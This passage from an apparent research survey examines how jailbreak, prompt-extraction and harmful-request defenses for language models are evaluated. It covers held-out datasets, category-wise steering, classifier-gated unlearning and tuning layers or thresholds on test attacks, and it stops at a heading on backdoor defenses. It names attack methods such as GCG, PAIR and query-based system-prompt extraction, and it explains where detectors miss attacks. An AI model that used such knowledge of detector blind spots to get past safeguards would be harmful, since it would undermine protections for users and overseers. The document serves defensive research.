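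Removing all 14 shortcuts lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features replaced them, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identify the dataset gives better evidence. This lowered the detector's score on new datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made practically no difference. If the 16 directions carried only information about the dataset, deleting them should have raised the score. The signals that identify a dataset thus seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other.

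Fomin tried seven standard remedies designed to help a classifier cope with unfamiliar sources, including that deletion. The table shows how each changed the overall leave-one-dataset-out result.

| Remedy | How it works | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Penalises signals that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
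| Reweighting by size | Gives prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Milder reweighting by size | Does the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Reweighting by category | Balances the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Removing shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | Sets 22 features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the methods came close to closing the gap of 8 points or more. The search for good settings was limited, particularly for domain-adversarial training, whose results varied from run to run, so better tuning might narrow the gap further.

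### Dataset or family?

Holding out a dataset does not always hold out its attack family, because another dataset may contain the same sort of attack. Fomin therefore ran a stricter test that held out a whole category at a time: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections or harmless prompts. Overall accuracy fell by another 2.6 points and AUC by another 2.8.

Nearly all the extra loss among attacks was in one category. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the two datasets in that category are very similar and training on one had improved accuracy on the other. Leaving out related datasets lowered accuracy by only about one point for jailbreaks (from 70.8% to 69.8%) and indirect injections (from 62.3% to 61.6%). On one collection of email attacks, the probe did 9.9 points better without the related datasets.

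So most of the loss occurs as soon as the dataset is new, even when its category is familiar. But the categories are broad, and two jailbreak datasets may have little in common. One of Fomin's contains mostly English role-play prompts, while the other contains mostly short attacks in many languages. Knowing the attack family might prove more useful if families were defined more narrowly.

### Tests in which a new family costs little

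Other researchers have held out attack families with almost no loss in performance. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu et al., 2026) presents a defense that makes a model refuse more jailbreaks without changing its original parameters. It adjusts 20% of the model's attention heads, the many small units in each layer that determine which earlier words the model draws on. The defense can learn which heads to adjust, and how far to turn each one's output up or down for a given prompt, from only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples.

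In the standard version, the 15 harmful examples were five plain harmful requests, five jailbreaks written by people and five made by GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. The team tested five models on 2,115 harmful prompts from nine sources, six of them absent from training, and the defended models rejected 96.58% on average. The team then trained a version on 15 plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks. It rejected 96.44%, so, taken at face value, knowing the attack families raised the rejection rate by 0.14 percentage points.

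There are several reasons to doubt that figure. The nine sources are less varied than they sound, since one is plain harmful requests with no attack attached and six are programs that search for effective strings, like GCG. Even with no defense, the models rejected 43% to 87% of the prompts, with an average of 71%. The standard version also had only five examples of each family, so it had little knowledge of any family to lose.

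The comparison is fairer when every version gets 15 examples. Obidov and colleagues also trained versions on human-written jailbreaks only and on GCG prompts only. The table shows the percentage of prompts rejected, averaged over the five models. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until it works.

| Trained on 15 | Plain requests | Human-written | GCG | PAIR | All nine |
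|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 99.3 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 96.4 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| GCG prompts | 99.1 | 93.7 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 |

Knowing the attack family helps here. The defense let through 1.1% of human-written jailbreaks when trained on examples of them and 5.6% when trained on plain requests. Training on human-written jailbreaks also helped greatly against PAIR, another family that produces fluent text, while training on GCG prompts did not. Some of the benefit may come from greater strictness, because the version trained on human-written jailbreaks gave a helpful answer to 97.0% of ordinary requests, compared with 98.5% for the version trained on plain requests.

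Still, the version without jailbreaks did well. With only 15 plain requests, it raised the rejection rate for human-written jailbreaks from 57% in undefended models to 94%. This is probably because the models have already learned to refuse, so the defense only needs to strengthen that behavior. But the team had tuned the method's settings on a validation set that included human-written and GCG jailbreaks, so this version did use some knowledge of the attacks. The harmless test requests also came from the same collection as those used in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the defense handles unfamiliar harmless requests.

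Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) report an even better result in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Their system, AdvGuard, protects the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, against attackers who try to extract it over many queries. It does not detect jailbreaks. One part screens individual queries. Another links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session, and once at least 30 queries are linked, it checks whether they are unusually alike. If they are, a classifier labels the pattern of links as a likely attack or not.

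The team trained this classifier on three families of extraction attack and tested it on a fourth, holding out each family in turn. On average, it caught 99.98% of attacks from the held-out family, with no false alarms.

The four families produce their queries differently: one paraphrases, one uses mathematical optimisation, one trains an attacking agent by trial and error, and one mutates existing prompts. But all four can send long runs of similar queries with the same goal, and the classifier receives only the strength and arrangement of the links, not the words. Its inputs may therefore be nearly identical across the four families, in which case leaving one out removes very little information.

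The harmless prompts for training and testing came from a single pool, so the harmless side of the test did not change. Elsewhere in the paper, the choice of harmless traffic clearly affects the results. When Nayan and colleagues mixed all four families into real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection, AdvGuard flagged 3.40% of the harmless queries, against 0.10% for another collection. In the paper's main tests, where the families were not held out, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of attacks. The test on unfamiliar attacks gave better results than the main tests, so it was probably easier and cannot show how much unfamiliarity reduces detection.

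These results are compatible with Fomin's. Leaving out a dataset, as Fomin did, changes the attack technique, the underlying requests, the formatting and often the harmless prompts, while the other two experiments changed only the technique. A detector can therefore pass a leave-one-family-out test and still fail on data from a new source. To rule that out, a test would have to hold out both the attack family and the source of the harmless prompts, which neither team did.

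### Detectors built without jailbreak examples

A detector that never trains on jailbreaks cannot learn the features of a particular jailbreak family. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* lists six earlier detectors of this kind and introduces another, MTK. It starts from a reference bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 plain harmful requests, and checks a new prompt in four steps:

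1. Record the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, in every layer.
2. In each layer, sort all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activity is to that of the new prompt.
3. Note the average position of the ten nearest harmless prompts. A low number means that the new prompt is in harmless company.
4. Compare the resulting series of numbers, one per layer, with the series typical of harmless prompts, and flag it if it is unusual.

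The defense treats a jailbreak as a harmful request inside a wrapper that disguises it. In the model's middle layers, the jailbreak's representation tends to resemble those of harmful requests, and in later layers it drifts towards those of harmless ones. An ordinary prompt's representation stays among the harmless ones throughout. The final step needs only harmless examples, because it checks for any departure from the path they normally take through the layers.

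Across ten jailbreak attacks and four models, MTK had an average AUC of 0.940 and beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. Its results also varied less between attacks. But its detection rate depends on how many false alarms a defender can accept. Against GCG, it caught 93% of attacks while flagging 5% of harmless prompts, 74% while flagging 1%, and 19% while flagging 0.1%.

MTK's reference bank contains no jailbreaks, but it is not independent of the test. The paper's own lists show that the bank and the test share sources, although the paper describes them as coming from different datasets. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, supplied part of the bank and all the requests that the team turned into test jailbreaks. OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, supplied 200 of the bank's harmless prompts and some of the test's harmless prompts.

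Another experiment suggests that the AdvBench overlap matters little. The team rebuilt one model's bank several times, each time from one harmful and one harmless source. Banks that used AdvBench did no better than those that used SafeRLHF, a separate collection of harmful requests. The average AUC across the rebuilt banks was 0.880, lower than with the mixed bank, possibly because they had less variety or because they lacked the OR-Bench prompts.

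The OR-Bench overlap is also a form of advance knowledge, though of harmless prompts instead of attacks. MTK flagged only 2% of the dangerous-sounding prompts, but its bank held examples of the same kind. For a fair comparison, seven other detectors received an equal number of these examples. The effect was largest for SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to judge each prompt. Its false alarms on such prompts fell from 55% to 26%, and it still caught 99% of the attacks. Most of the others also raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer attacks.

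## Knowing the category of the request

Some safety methods treat each category of harm differently, for example by using one intervention for requests about fraud and another for hate speech. These methods work only if something identifies the category of each request. The category is what the request is about, unlike the attack family, which is the technique used to get it past the defenses. In a test, the dataset's labels can supply the category, but real requests don't come with labels.

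### One steering vector per category

A steering vector is a direction that a defender adds to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) computed a separate vector for each category of harm, and *SAFESTEER* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea further. One of its examples is a character in a crime game who must be able to talk about crime but avoid a few specific subjects.

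SafeSteer records the model's activity at a chosen layer while the model processes two sets of text, and subtracts one average from the other:

vector for category c = average activity on safe text − average activity on unsafe text in category c

If the activity consisted of only two numbers, with averages of (2, 1) for safe text and (5, 1) for unsafe text, the vector would be (−3, 0). When the model answers a request, SafeSteer adds the vector at the same layer:

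new activity = old activity + m × vector for category c

The multiplier m sets the strength. The formula requires a category c, but SafeSteer has no component that predicts it. Ghosh and colleagues used test prompts that the dataset had already sorted by category and applied the matching vector to each group. With the category supplied this way, Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers fell from 80% to 0.7% for child abuse, from 85% to 3% for terrorism and organised crime, and from 61% to 3% for hate speech.

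A defender could avoid the choice by applying one vector to every request, which might suit a game developer with a single forbidden subject. The vector would then also affect harmless requests, which the paper does not test. Steering can damage the text. For Llama-2-7B, one version of the vectors cut unsafe answers from 80% to zero in two categories, but three of the four sample answers from that version are strings of disconnected words.

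### What a wrong choice costs

In a hypothetical system, the right vector blocks 95% of attacks and a wrong one blocks 40%. The router, which is the component that picks the vector, is right 70% of the time. The system therefore blocks:

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 40% = 78.5%

A test that supplies the true category would report 95%, so the oracle gap, the part of the score that a defender could not reproduce, is 16.5 points. In general:

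oracle gap = share of wrong choices × (success with the right vector − success with a wrong one)

A single vector for all kinds of harm that blocked 80% of attacks would beat this system, even though 95% looks far better in a results table. The router would have to choose the correct category about 73% of the time to match the single vector.

Because most real traffic is harmless, the router must also be able to choose no vector, which allows two more kinds of error. Suppose that in every 100 attacks, 10 of the 30 misrouted ones pass as harmless, and that the unsteered model refuses only 10% of those. The system then blocks 75.5% of attacks, and the gap grows to 19.5 points. If the router also assigns a harm category to 6% of harmless requests, and the steered model refuses half of those, the benign refusal rate rises by 3 points. A test with true labels would not show any of this increase,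 because the labels keep harmless requests away from the vectors.

Direct comparisons of true and predicted categories are hard to find in safety research, but two papers on other kinds of routing show how much the effect of routing errors can vary. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tests systems that choose a label for a piece of text. In the main tests, each system receives a group of labels known to include the right one. When a trained router chose the group instead, it was wrong for 279 of 4,500 examples in one dataset and 75 of 1,076 in another, and every system lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy. Routing errors do the most harm possible in this setup because a system given the wrong group cannot choose the right label.

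*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), which studies how to send each query to the most suitable language model, found that predicted group labels gave almost all the benefit of the true ones. Presumably a model that suits one group often suits similar groups too, so a wrong label would do little harm.

Correct routing doesn't guarantee a correct result either. *Jev-Guard* (2026) presents a guard that matches each action of an AI agent to a written policy and then judges the action. In 41 compliance cases, the guard reached the right policy both by itself and when the test supplied the answer, but its safety verdict was correct in only 18.

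### True labels and equal weights in image generation

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) explicitly compare an oracle with a setting that needs no labels. They compute safety vectors in a language model, convert them to fit an image generator's text-processing part, and add them when the generator processes a prompt. They test this on 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark that labels each prompt with categories such as violence or sexual content. An attack succeeds if either of two detectors flags the resulting image.

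Without steering, 30.7% of the prompts succeeded against the generator Flux1-Schnell. A single vector for all harm, taken from Llama-3.1-8B, reduced this to between 3.8% and 11.4%, depending on the conversion method. The team then replaced the single vector with six category vectors. The uniform setting weighted all six equally, while the oracle setting used the benchmark's labels to select the relevant ones. At a similar match between images and captions, the oracle setting had the lowest attack success rate, followed by the uniform setting and then the single vector. The paper presents this comparison only in charts, which show the order more clearly than the size of the gaps.

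Any defender can use equal weights, so a perfect router could add at most the difference between the two settings. A poor router could do worse than equal weights. The true labels also did not always have a matching vector. I2P has a self-harm category, but there was no self-harm vector, so self-harm prompts received the violence vector.

Poppi and colleagues also use the word "oracle" for a vector computed from unsafe prompts in the image generator itself, which they describe as an upper bound on their method's performance. With that vector, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time, which is worse than the 3.3% with the best converted vector, taken from the language model Mistral-7B. The better information therefore did not give an upper bound, because the method that used it was not the best possible one.

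### Predicting the category from the model's activity

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, replace the label with a prediction. Their method, CAM-Steer, gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 for each of seven categories:

1. For each category, compare the model's activity with the average for safe examples and the average for unsafe ones.
2. Set the score to 0 if the result is typical of safe examples, and raise it towards 1 as the activity comes to resemble the unsafe ones.
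3. Combine the seven steering directions, weighting each by its score.
4. Use the same scores to decide how strongly to steer.

The paper states that SafeSteer, one of the methods in its comparison, received the true category of every request. Even so, SafeSteer raised the share of harmful prompts that got a safe response on Llama-3.1-8B only from 72.4% to 81.8%, compared with 87.1% for a method that uses a single direction for all requests and 92.7% for CAM-Steer. For sexual content, SafeSteer lowered the share from 88.5% to 75.5% despite having the correct category. The single-direction method did worse than CAM-Steer on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, scoring 85% against 96%.

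These methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the value of the label. Changing one part of CAM-Steer at a time gives a better estimate of it. When Wang and colleagues weighted all seven directions equally, the share of safe responses fell by 1.3 to 2.6 points across three models. When they used only the highest-scoring category, it fell by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Knowing which category applied therefore helped little once the system had decided to intervene. But none of the variants used the true labels, so the oracle gap for CAM-Steer is still unknown.

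CAM-Steer mistakenly intervened on 0% of ordinary, harmless test requests with Qwen3-8B, 3.8% with Llama-3.1-8B and 16.2% with Gemma-2-9B. Even on Gemma, performance held up because most of the mistaken interventions were weak. Unlike a router that only switches a vector on or off, CAM-Steer can therefore limit the damage from a wrong prediction by making the intervention's strength depend on the risk score.

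### Conditional steering

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, conditional activation steering (CAST), which uses a single vector to make the model refuse, so there is no need to choose between interventions. CAST also has a "condition vector" for each subject, which captures how the model's activity on prompts about that subject differs from its activity on other prompts. If the activity on a new prompt matches a condition vector closely enough, CAST adds the refusal vector. Otherwise it leaves the model's activity unchanged.

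Developers can combine conditions into rules, such as refusing anything that is hate speech or adult content. If CAST confuses the two, the model still refuses, so mistaking one forbidden category for another has no effect in the formula above. Only confusing a forbidden category with a permitted one matters.

Lee and colleagues tested a general condition for harmful requests on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage refused before and after adding CAST.

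| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The harmless prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training examples, which probably made them easier to recognise. CAST did worse in Wang and colleagues' tests on a different dataset, where it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe responses from 72.4% to 69.1%.

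Later methods often omit the separate yes-or-no decision. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a rule that produces almost no steering for harmless prompts and a refusal vector for malicious ones. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) steers in proportion to how far the model's activity already points towards refusal, and does not steer if that activity points the other way.

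*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) aims to protect models in languages with little training data. Its method also depends on deciding whether a request is harmful, but a wrong decision can do more damage. A classifier determines whether the method adds a harmfulness direction, which encourages refusal, or removes it. If the classifier mistakes an attack for a harmless request, the attack could be more likely to succeed than with no defense at all.

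### Classifiers that gate unlearning

Unlearning requires the same kind of decision when developers leave the model intact and only block access to the forgotten subject. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to predict whether a prompt concerns that subject. If the classifier predicts that it does, their system distorts the numbers that represent the prompt's words before the model processes them. Other prompts pass through unchanged.

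This reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64.2% to 24.7%, about the level of random guessing. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed at 58.9%. Because the model retains all its knowledge, these results depend on how well the classifier recognises the subject.

Each question in the benchmark began with a standard line naming its subject, and the first classifiers learned to rely on that line and ignore the question itself. The line gave away the category, which real users do not state in a fixed format. After other researchers pointed this out, Liu and colleagues removed the line from the training data and trained a new classifier with additional examples.

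They also tested the classifier with one subject barely represented in training. It had to recognise hazardous questions in three subjects after training on 100 examples from biology, 100 from cybersecurity and 2 from chemistry. The table shows its error rates, in percent, under three rules for deciding when to flag a prompt.

| Rule | Hazardous questions missed | Other exam questions flagged | General questions flagged |
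|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if more likely than not | 26.8 | 8.4 | 18.5 |
| Threshold tuned on separate data | 27.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Flag all uncertain cases | 12.5 | 10.2 | 8.4 |

The third rule misses less than half as many hazardous questions as the second, but it flags far more harmless ones. Changing the threshold cannot make up for the missing chemistry examples. With 100 synthetic questions for each of the three subjects, the tuned classifier missed 0.9% of hazardous questions and flagged 0.7% of general ones.

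Unusual wording also caused errors. In another task, the classifier had to recognise questions about certain fictional authors. It recognised all of them in their original form but missed 7.5% when jailbreak-like text was added at the beginning or end. Training on rewritten prompts reduced the miss rate to 1.75%. *GUARD* (2025) keeps the general design, but its classifier uses the model's own internal representation of the prompt.

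### Requests that fit two categories or none

A router that must choose one category will get some requests partly wrong, however accurate it is. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request involving both suicide and firearms. Two of the methods they compared gave crisis advice but then added dangerous details about firearms, which CAM-Steer withheld. On 628 prompts with two to five harm labels each, CAM-Steer raised the share of safe responses from Qwen3-8B from 83.3% to 88.9%. SafeSteer, which was given the true labels, reached 87.3%.

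A classifier can also confuse neighbouring subjects when only one of them is forbidden. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to block law questions, and it also flagged 8 of 108 questions on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep answering. Lee and colleagues found that rules in CAST can interfere with each other, because removing refusals for some subjects can weaken the refusals added for others.

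A request may also belong to a category that nobody planned for. *False Floors* (2026) examines routers that choose between language models on safety grounds. One router's AUC was 0.86 when the training and test data covered the same categories, but 0.65 when the test categories were new. The paper argues that using familiar categories is legitimate if the traffic stays the same. A defender who expects new kinds of request should plan on the lower figure.

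CAST can handle unknown categories by reversing the condition. A health assistant can refuse everything that does not look like a health question, so its developers need not list every other subject. Lee and colleagues found that this also worked on four categories absent from training, including gambling and malware. It worked better when the permitted subject was clearly distinct from the rest. The approach suits a specialised assistant but not a general one, which would have to refuse most harmless requests.

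## Choosing layers, thresholds and settings on the test attacks

When researchers choose a defense's layers, thresholds and other settings by how well they perform on the test attacks (oracle selection), the reported score depends on knowing those attacks. This is true even if the method never trained on them and receives no extra information at run time. Arp and colleagues call this "biased parameter selection" and list it among the pitfalls of security research.

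### What the choice of settings is worth

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied image classifiers that train on several domains (kinds of images, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons) and must then work on a new one, such as sketches. Many earlier papers on this problem did not explain how the settings were chosen, so readers could not rule out that the choice relied on the test data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, because it also requires an assumption about how the test data relates to the training data. They therefore regard an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings as incomplete, and hold its designers responsible for supplying one. They compared three rules:

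- **Training-domain validation** holds back a fifth of the images from each familiar domain and picks the settings that do best on them. It assumes that the new domain resembles the familiar ones.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains repeatedly, each time without one familiar domain, and picks the settings that do best on the missing domains. It assumes that the new domain differs from the familiar ones in much the same way as they differ from each other.
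- **Oracle selection** picks the settings that do best on a fifth of the images from the test domain.

They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ordinary training and of invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, contains handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label.

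| Rule for choosing settings | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Across the nine algorithms in the study, oracle selection added about 2 points to the average accuracy, but the gains were very uneven. IRM gained 18 points on Colored MNIST and little elsewhere, which still moved its average from one point behind ordinary training to slightly ahead. Oracle selection can therefore change which method looks best, in addition to raising scores overall.

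Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz want researchers to label oracle results and to state how they limited access to the test domain, because researchers with unlimited access could train on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed themselves 20 checks per algorithm, one for each combination of settings, always at the end of training. Another option is to add random noise to each accuracy figure before the researcher sees it, so that repeated checks reveal less about the test data. A limit can also make the oracle result too low, because a good combination may not be among the 20, which is one reason to treat such results as only a rough upper bound.

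### How much of the gain is luck

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on one part of the test domain and measured accuracy on the rest. Choosing a layer and reporting its score on the same attacks inflates the score further, because the best-scoring layer does well on those attacks partly by chance.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe at any of them would catch 80% of attacks in the long run. The researchers test all 32 probes on the same 100 attacks. The standard error of each result is:

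√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

Some layers will therefore score 76% and others 84% by chance. If the errors are independent, the best of 32 scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true rate, or about 88%. The layer with that score will still catch only 80% of new attacks, like the others.

In practice the errors are correlated, because neighbouring layers carry similar information and tend to miss the same attacks. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation r, the expected boost is multiplied by roughly √(1 − r). It is about 4 points when r = 0.75, and zero when all the layers miss the same attacks. A larger test also reduces the boost, to about 2.6 points with 1,000 attacks and independent errors.

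Testing on new attacks from the same families would reveal this luck, but it would not reveal that a layer works well only on those families. Imagine that layer A catches 95% of role-play jailbreaks and 50% of ciphers, while layer B catches 80% of both. Layer A will score about 15 points higher on a test made up of role-play jailbreaks, however many the test contains. If the defender then faces ciphers, layer A will catch 50% of them, 30 points fewer than layer B would.

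### Small training sets and large tuning sets

Some defenses need very few training examples, which makes them attractive when known attacks are scarce. But that advantage disappears if their designers needed many more examples to choose the settings.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) studied this problem in research on how well language models learn a task from a handful of examples. They found that other researchers had often used large sets of labeled examples to choose the prompt's wording and other settings. They call this "tuned few-shot learning" and argue that the fair comparison is with a method that trains on all of those examples. In "true few-shot learning", the same handful of examples must be used both to learn the task and to choose the prompt and settings.

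To measure the difference, the team gave nine language models five examples of each of 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, and about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. They first chose among the prompts by cross-validation, checking how well the model predicted each example from the other four. They also tried choosing by how well it predicted each example from the ones before it. Both methods chose prompts 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt, which the team identified using held-out examples. The methods closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one.

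Cross-validation was also an unreliable way to choose prompts. For most model sizes, its choice had only a 56% chance of beating a random prompt. It was no more reliable for the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, where it found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess. In a separate test on eight tasks, choosing the settings of a leading few-shot method without extra examples lowered its performance by 2% to 10%.

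AttentionSwitch's settings were tuned on additional examples beyond the 30 used for training. A defender with only those 30 would have to choose the settings some other way, and might do worse.

### Rules for choosing a layer

A defender cannot test each layer on future attacks, so a defense needs a rule for choosing the layer from data the defender already has. Only some of these rules require examples of jailbreaks.

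Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, use jailbreaks. Their defense monitors the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. A disguised request may look harmless at first, but the activity tends to become more like that for malicious requests as the model spells out the harmful content. If this continues for three steps in a row, TrajGuard pauses and asks a language model, by default the protected model itself, whether the answer so far is unsafe. It monitors eight layers, which the team chose as follows:

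1. In each layer, record the activity for malicious instructions and draw a boundary around 90% of them.
2. Add a small change in a random direction to the activity for a jailbreak, and increase it until the result is outside the boundary.
3. Repeat this for many jailbreaks and directions, and take the median size of the change.
4. Keep the eight layers with the smallest medians.

The team reasons that if a small change is enough, the layer is sensitive to the features that matter for safety. But a jailbreak that starts outside the boundary needs no change, so the rule can also favour layers in which jailbreaks do not resemble malicious instructions. The paper has no results for other layer choices, so it is unclear how well the rule works.

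To avoid leakage, the team chose the layers using jailbreaks that shared no prompts or templates with the test set, so a layer could not be chosen just because it happened to suit particular test prompts. The paper does not specify whether the two sets shared attack families, which is possible even when their templates differ.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, choose a layer by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. Their defense, DDPO, reads the activity at one layer and passes it to a small network, which produces an extra vector for the next layer to process. This vector steers the model towards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. For each layer, the team calculated:

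score of layer = average cosine similarity between the activity for a harmful prompt and the activity for a harmless one

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. DDPO uses the layer with the lowest score, where the two kinds of prompt differ most. In the five models tested, that layer was 62% to 81% of the way through the network.

Any defender can collect harmful and harmless prompts, so this rule is easy to apply, although the paper doesn't specify whether the harmful prompts included jailbreaks. The small network was trained on 50 examples of GCG and human-written jailbreaks. With DDPO, 0.4% to 1.4% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model, and seven of the nine attack types were absent from training. But as with TrajGuard, the paper reports no defense results for other layers.

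A layer chosen by a rule based on jailbreaks may work well only for the known ones. Basing the rule on plain harmful requests avoids this problem, but the chosen layer may be useful for recognising such requests only when they are undisguised. Neither paper compares the two kinds of rule within the same defense, so it is unclear from these papers which is better.

The choice of harmless prompts matters too. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for layers where their defense's signal best separated school mathematics problems from two collections of harmful requests. Many layers did this almost perfectly. When general harmless instructions replaced the mathematics problems, the separation was much weaker, and in some layers no better than chance. A layer that seems to detect harm may therefore only be distinguishing mathematics from other text. Fomin's best layers also varied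 between datasets.

### TERM's grid of layers

TERM measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text. If attention is more spread out while the model writes than it was at the end of the prompt, TERM weakens or reverses one layer's contribution to the model's activity. It therefore needs a detection layer, where it measures attention, and an intervention layer, where it makes the change.

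Dang and colleagues tested 15 combinations of these layers on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Every combination blocked 94% to 100% of attacks, averaged over GCG and a collection called Jailbroken. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Detection layer | Intervention at 8 | at 12 | at 16 | at 24 | at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
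| 8 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 98.8 |
| 12 | – | 1.2 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 98.8 |
| 16 | – | – | 10.8 | 6.4 | 98.8 |
| 24 | – | – | – | 6.8 | 96.8 |
| 32 | – | – | – | – | 96.4 |

Detecting at layer 24 and intervening at layer 32 blocked every attack, but it also refused 96.8% of the harmless prompts. The team counted any failure to give a substantive answer as a refusal, so the model may have been producing nonsense. Someone choosing layers by attack results alone might pick this setting, so researchers must also consider the refusal rate on harmless prompts, and a defender needs realistic harmless prompts to measure it.

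TERM's main tests on this model used layer 12 for both steps, the combination with the lowest XSTest refusal rate in the grid. The average across combinations without layer 32 is 7.1%, about the same as the 7.2% for the model with no defense. AdaSteer, the strongest competing defense on this model, had a rate of 1.6%. TERM's lead over AdaSteer on XSTest therefore depends on choosing exactly the right combination of layers.

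The grid used two of the main tests' seven attacks and one of their two sets of harmless prompts. Choosing the layers from this grid would have been oracle selection, but Dang and colleagues say they based their choice on the comparison with mathematics problems. In the paper's tests of TERM's other settings, the default values also had the lowest or joint-lowest refusal rate on XSTest. Tuning on the test would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that it happened.

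TERM's good performance on this model extends to data outside the grid. With layer 12, it blocked 89% to 99% of each of the other five attacks. On OKTest, the second set of harmless prompts, it refused 1.7%, compared with 4.0% for the undefended model and 2.7% for AdaSteer.

### Thresholds

A detector gives each prompt or answer a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A defender can choose the threshold without any attacks, for example by scoring 1,000 harmless prompts and setting it so that only the ten highest scores exceed it, for a false-alarm rate of 1%. Oracle selection instead means picking the threshold with the best test result, sometimes a different one for each attack. This can make a large difference, since the best threshold varied widely between Fomin's datasets. Reporting only the AUC avoids the choice, but doesn't show what the detector would achieve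 at a threshold the defender could set.

A threshold set on harmless data can still cause too many false alarms if the real traffic is different. Liu and colleagues set TrajGuard's threshold above 99.5% of the scores on harmless validation data, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%. Yet when they switched off the second check by a language model, the false-alarm rate on the harmless test prompts was 18.4%. This may be partly because these prompts included XSTest. With the second check on, TrajGuard called the language model 0.47 times per XSTest prompt but only 0.06 times per ordinary request. Long answers may also have contributed, since each gives many chances for a false alarm. The language model dismissed most of the false alarms, so TrajGuard as a whole added only 1 to 1.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

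The team also varied the threshold in tests against GCG to find the best balance between attack success and the number of calls to the language model. This helps explain the trade-off, but if a defender chose the threshold from these results, GCG would no longer be a fair test of the defense.

For another setting, TrajGuard uses a value that was not the best on the test. It averages its scores over a window of eight steps, although a window of 12 would have lowered attack success on the model Vicuna-7B from 5% to 3% and slightly reduced false alarms. The team kept the shorter window because it causes less delay.

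Harmless data can be used to set a detector's threshold, but it cannot show whether high or low values of the signal are suspicious. Dang and colleagues tested TERM's signal as a detector by itself, with thresholds based on harmless prompts outside the test portion. When they assumed that high values were suspicious, it caught almost no attacks. A version with the correct direction caught 77% within 32 steps, on average across three models and seven attacks. Choosing the correct direction requires either labeled attacks or a reliable theory of how attacks affect the signal. The test portions contained new prompts but no new attack families, so the direction might be wrong for an unfamiliar attack.

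### Tuning backdoor defenses on known backdoors

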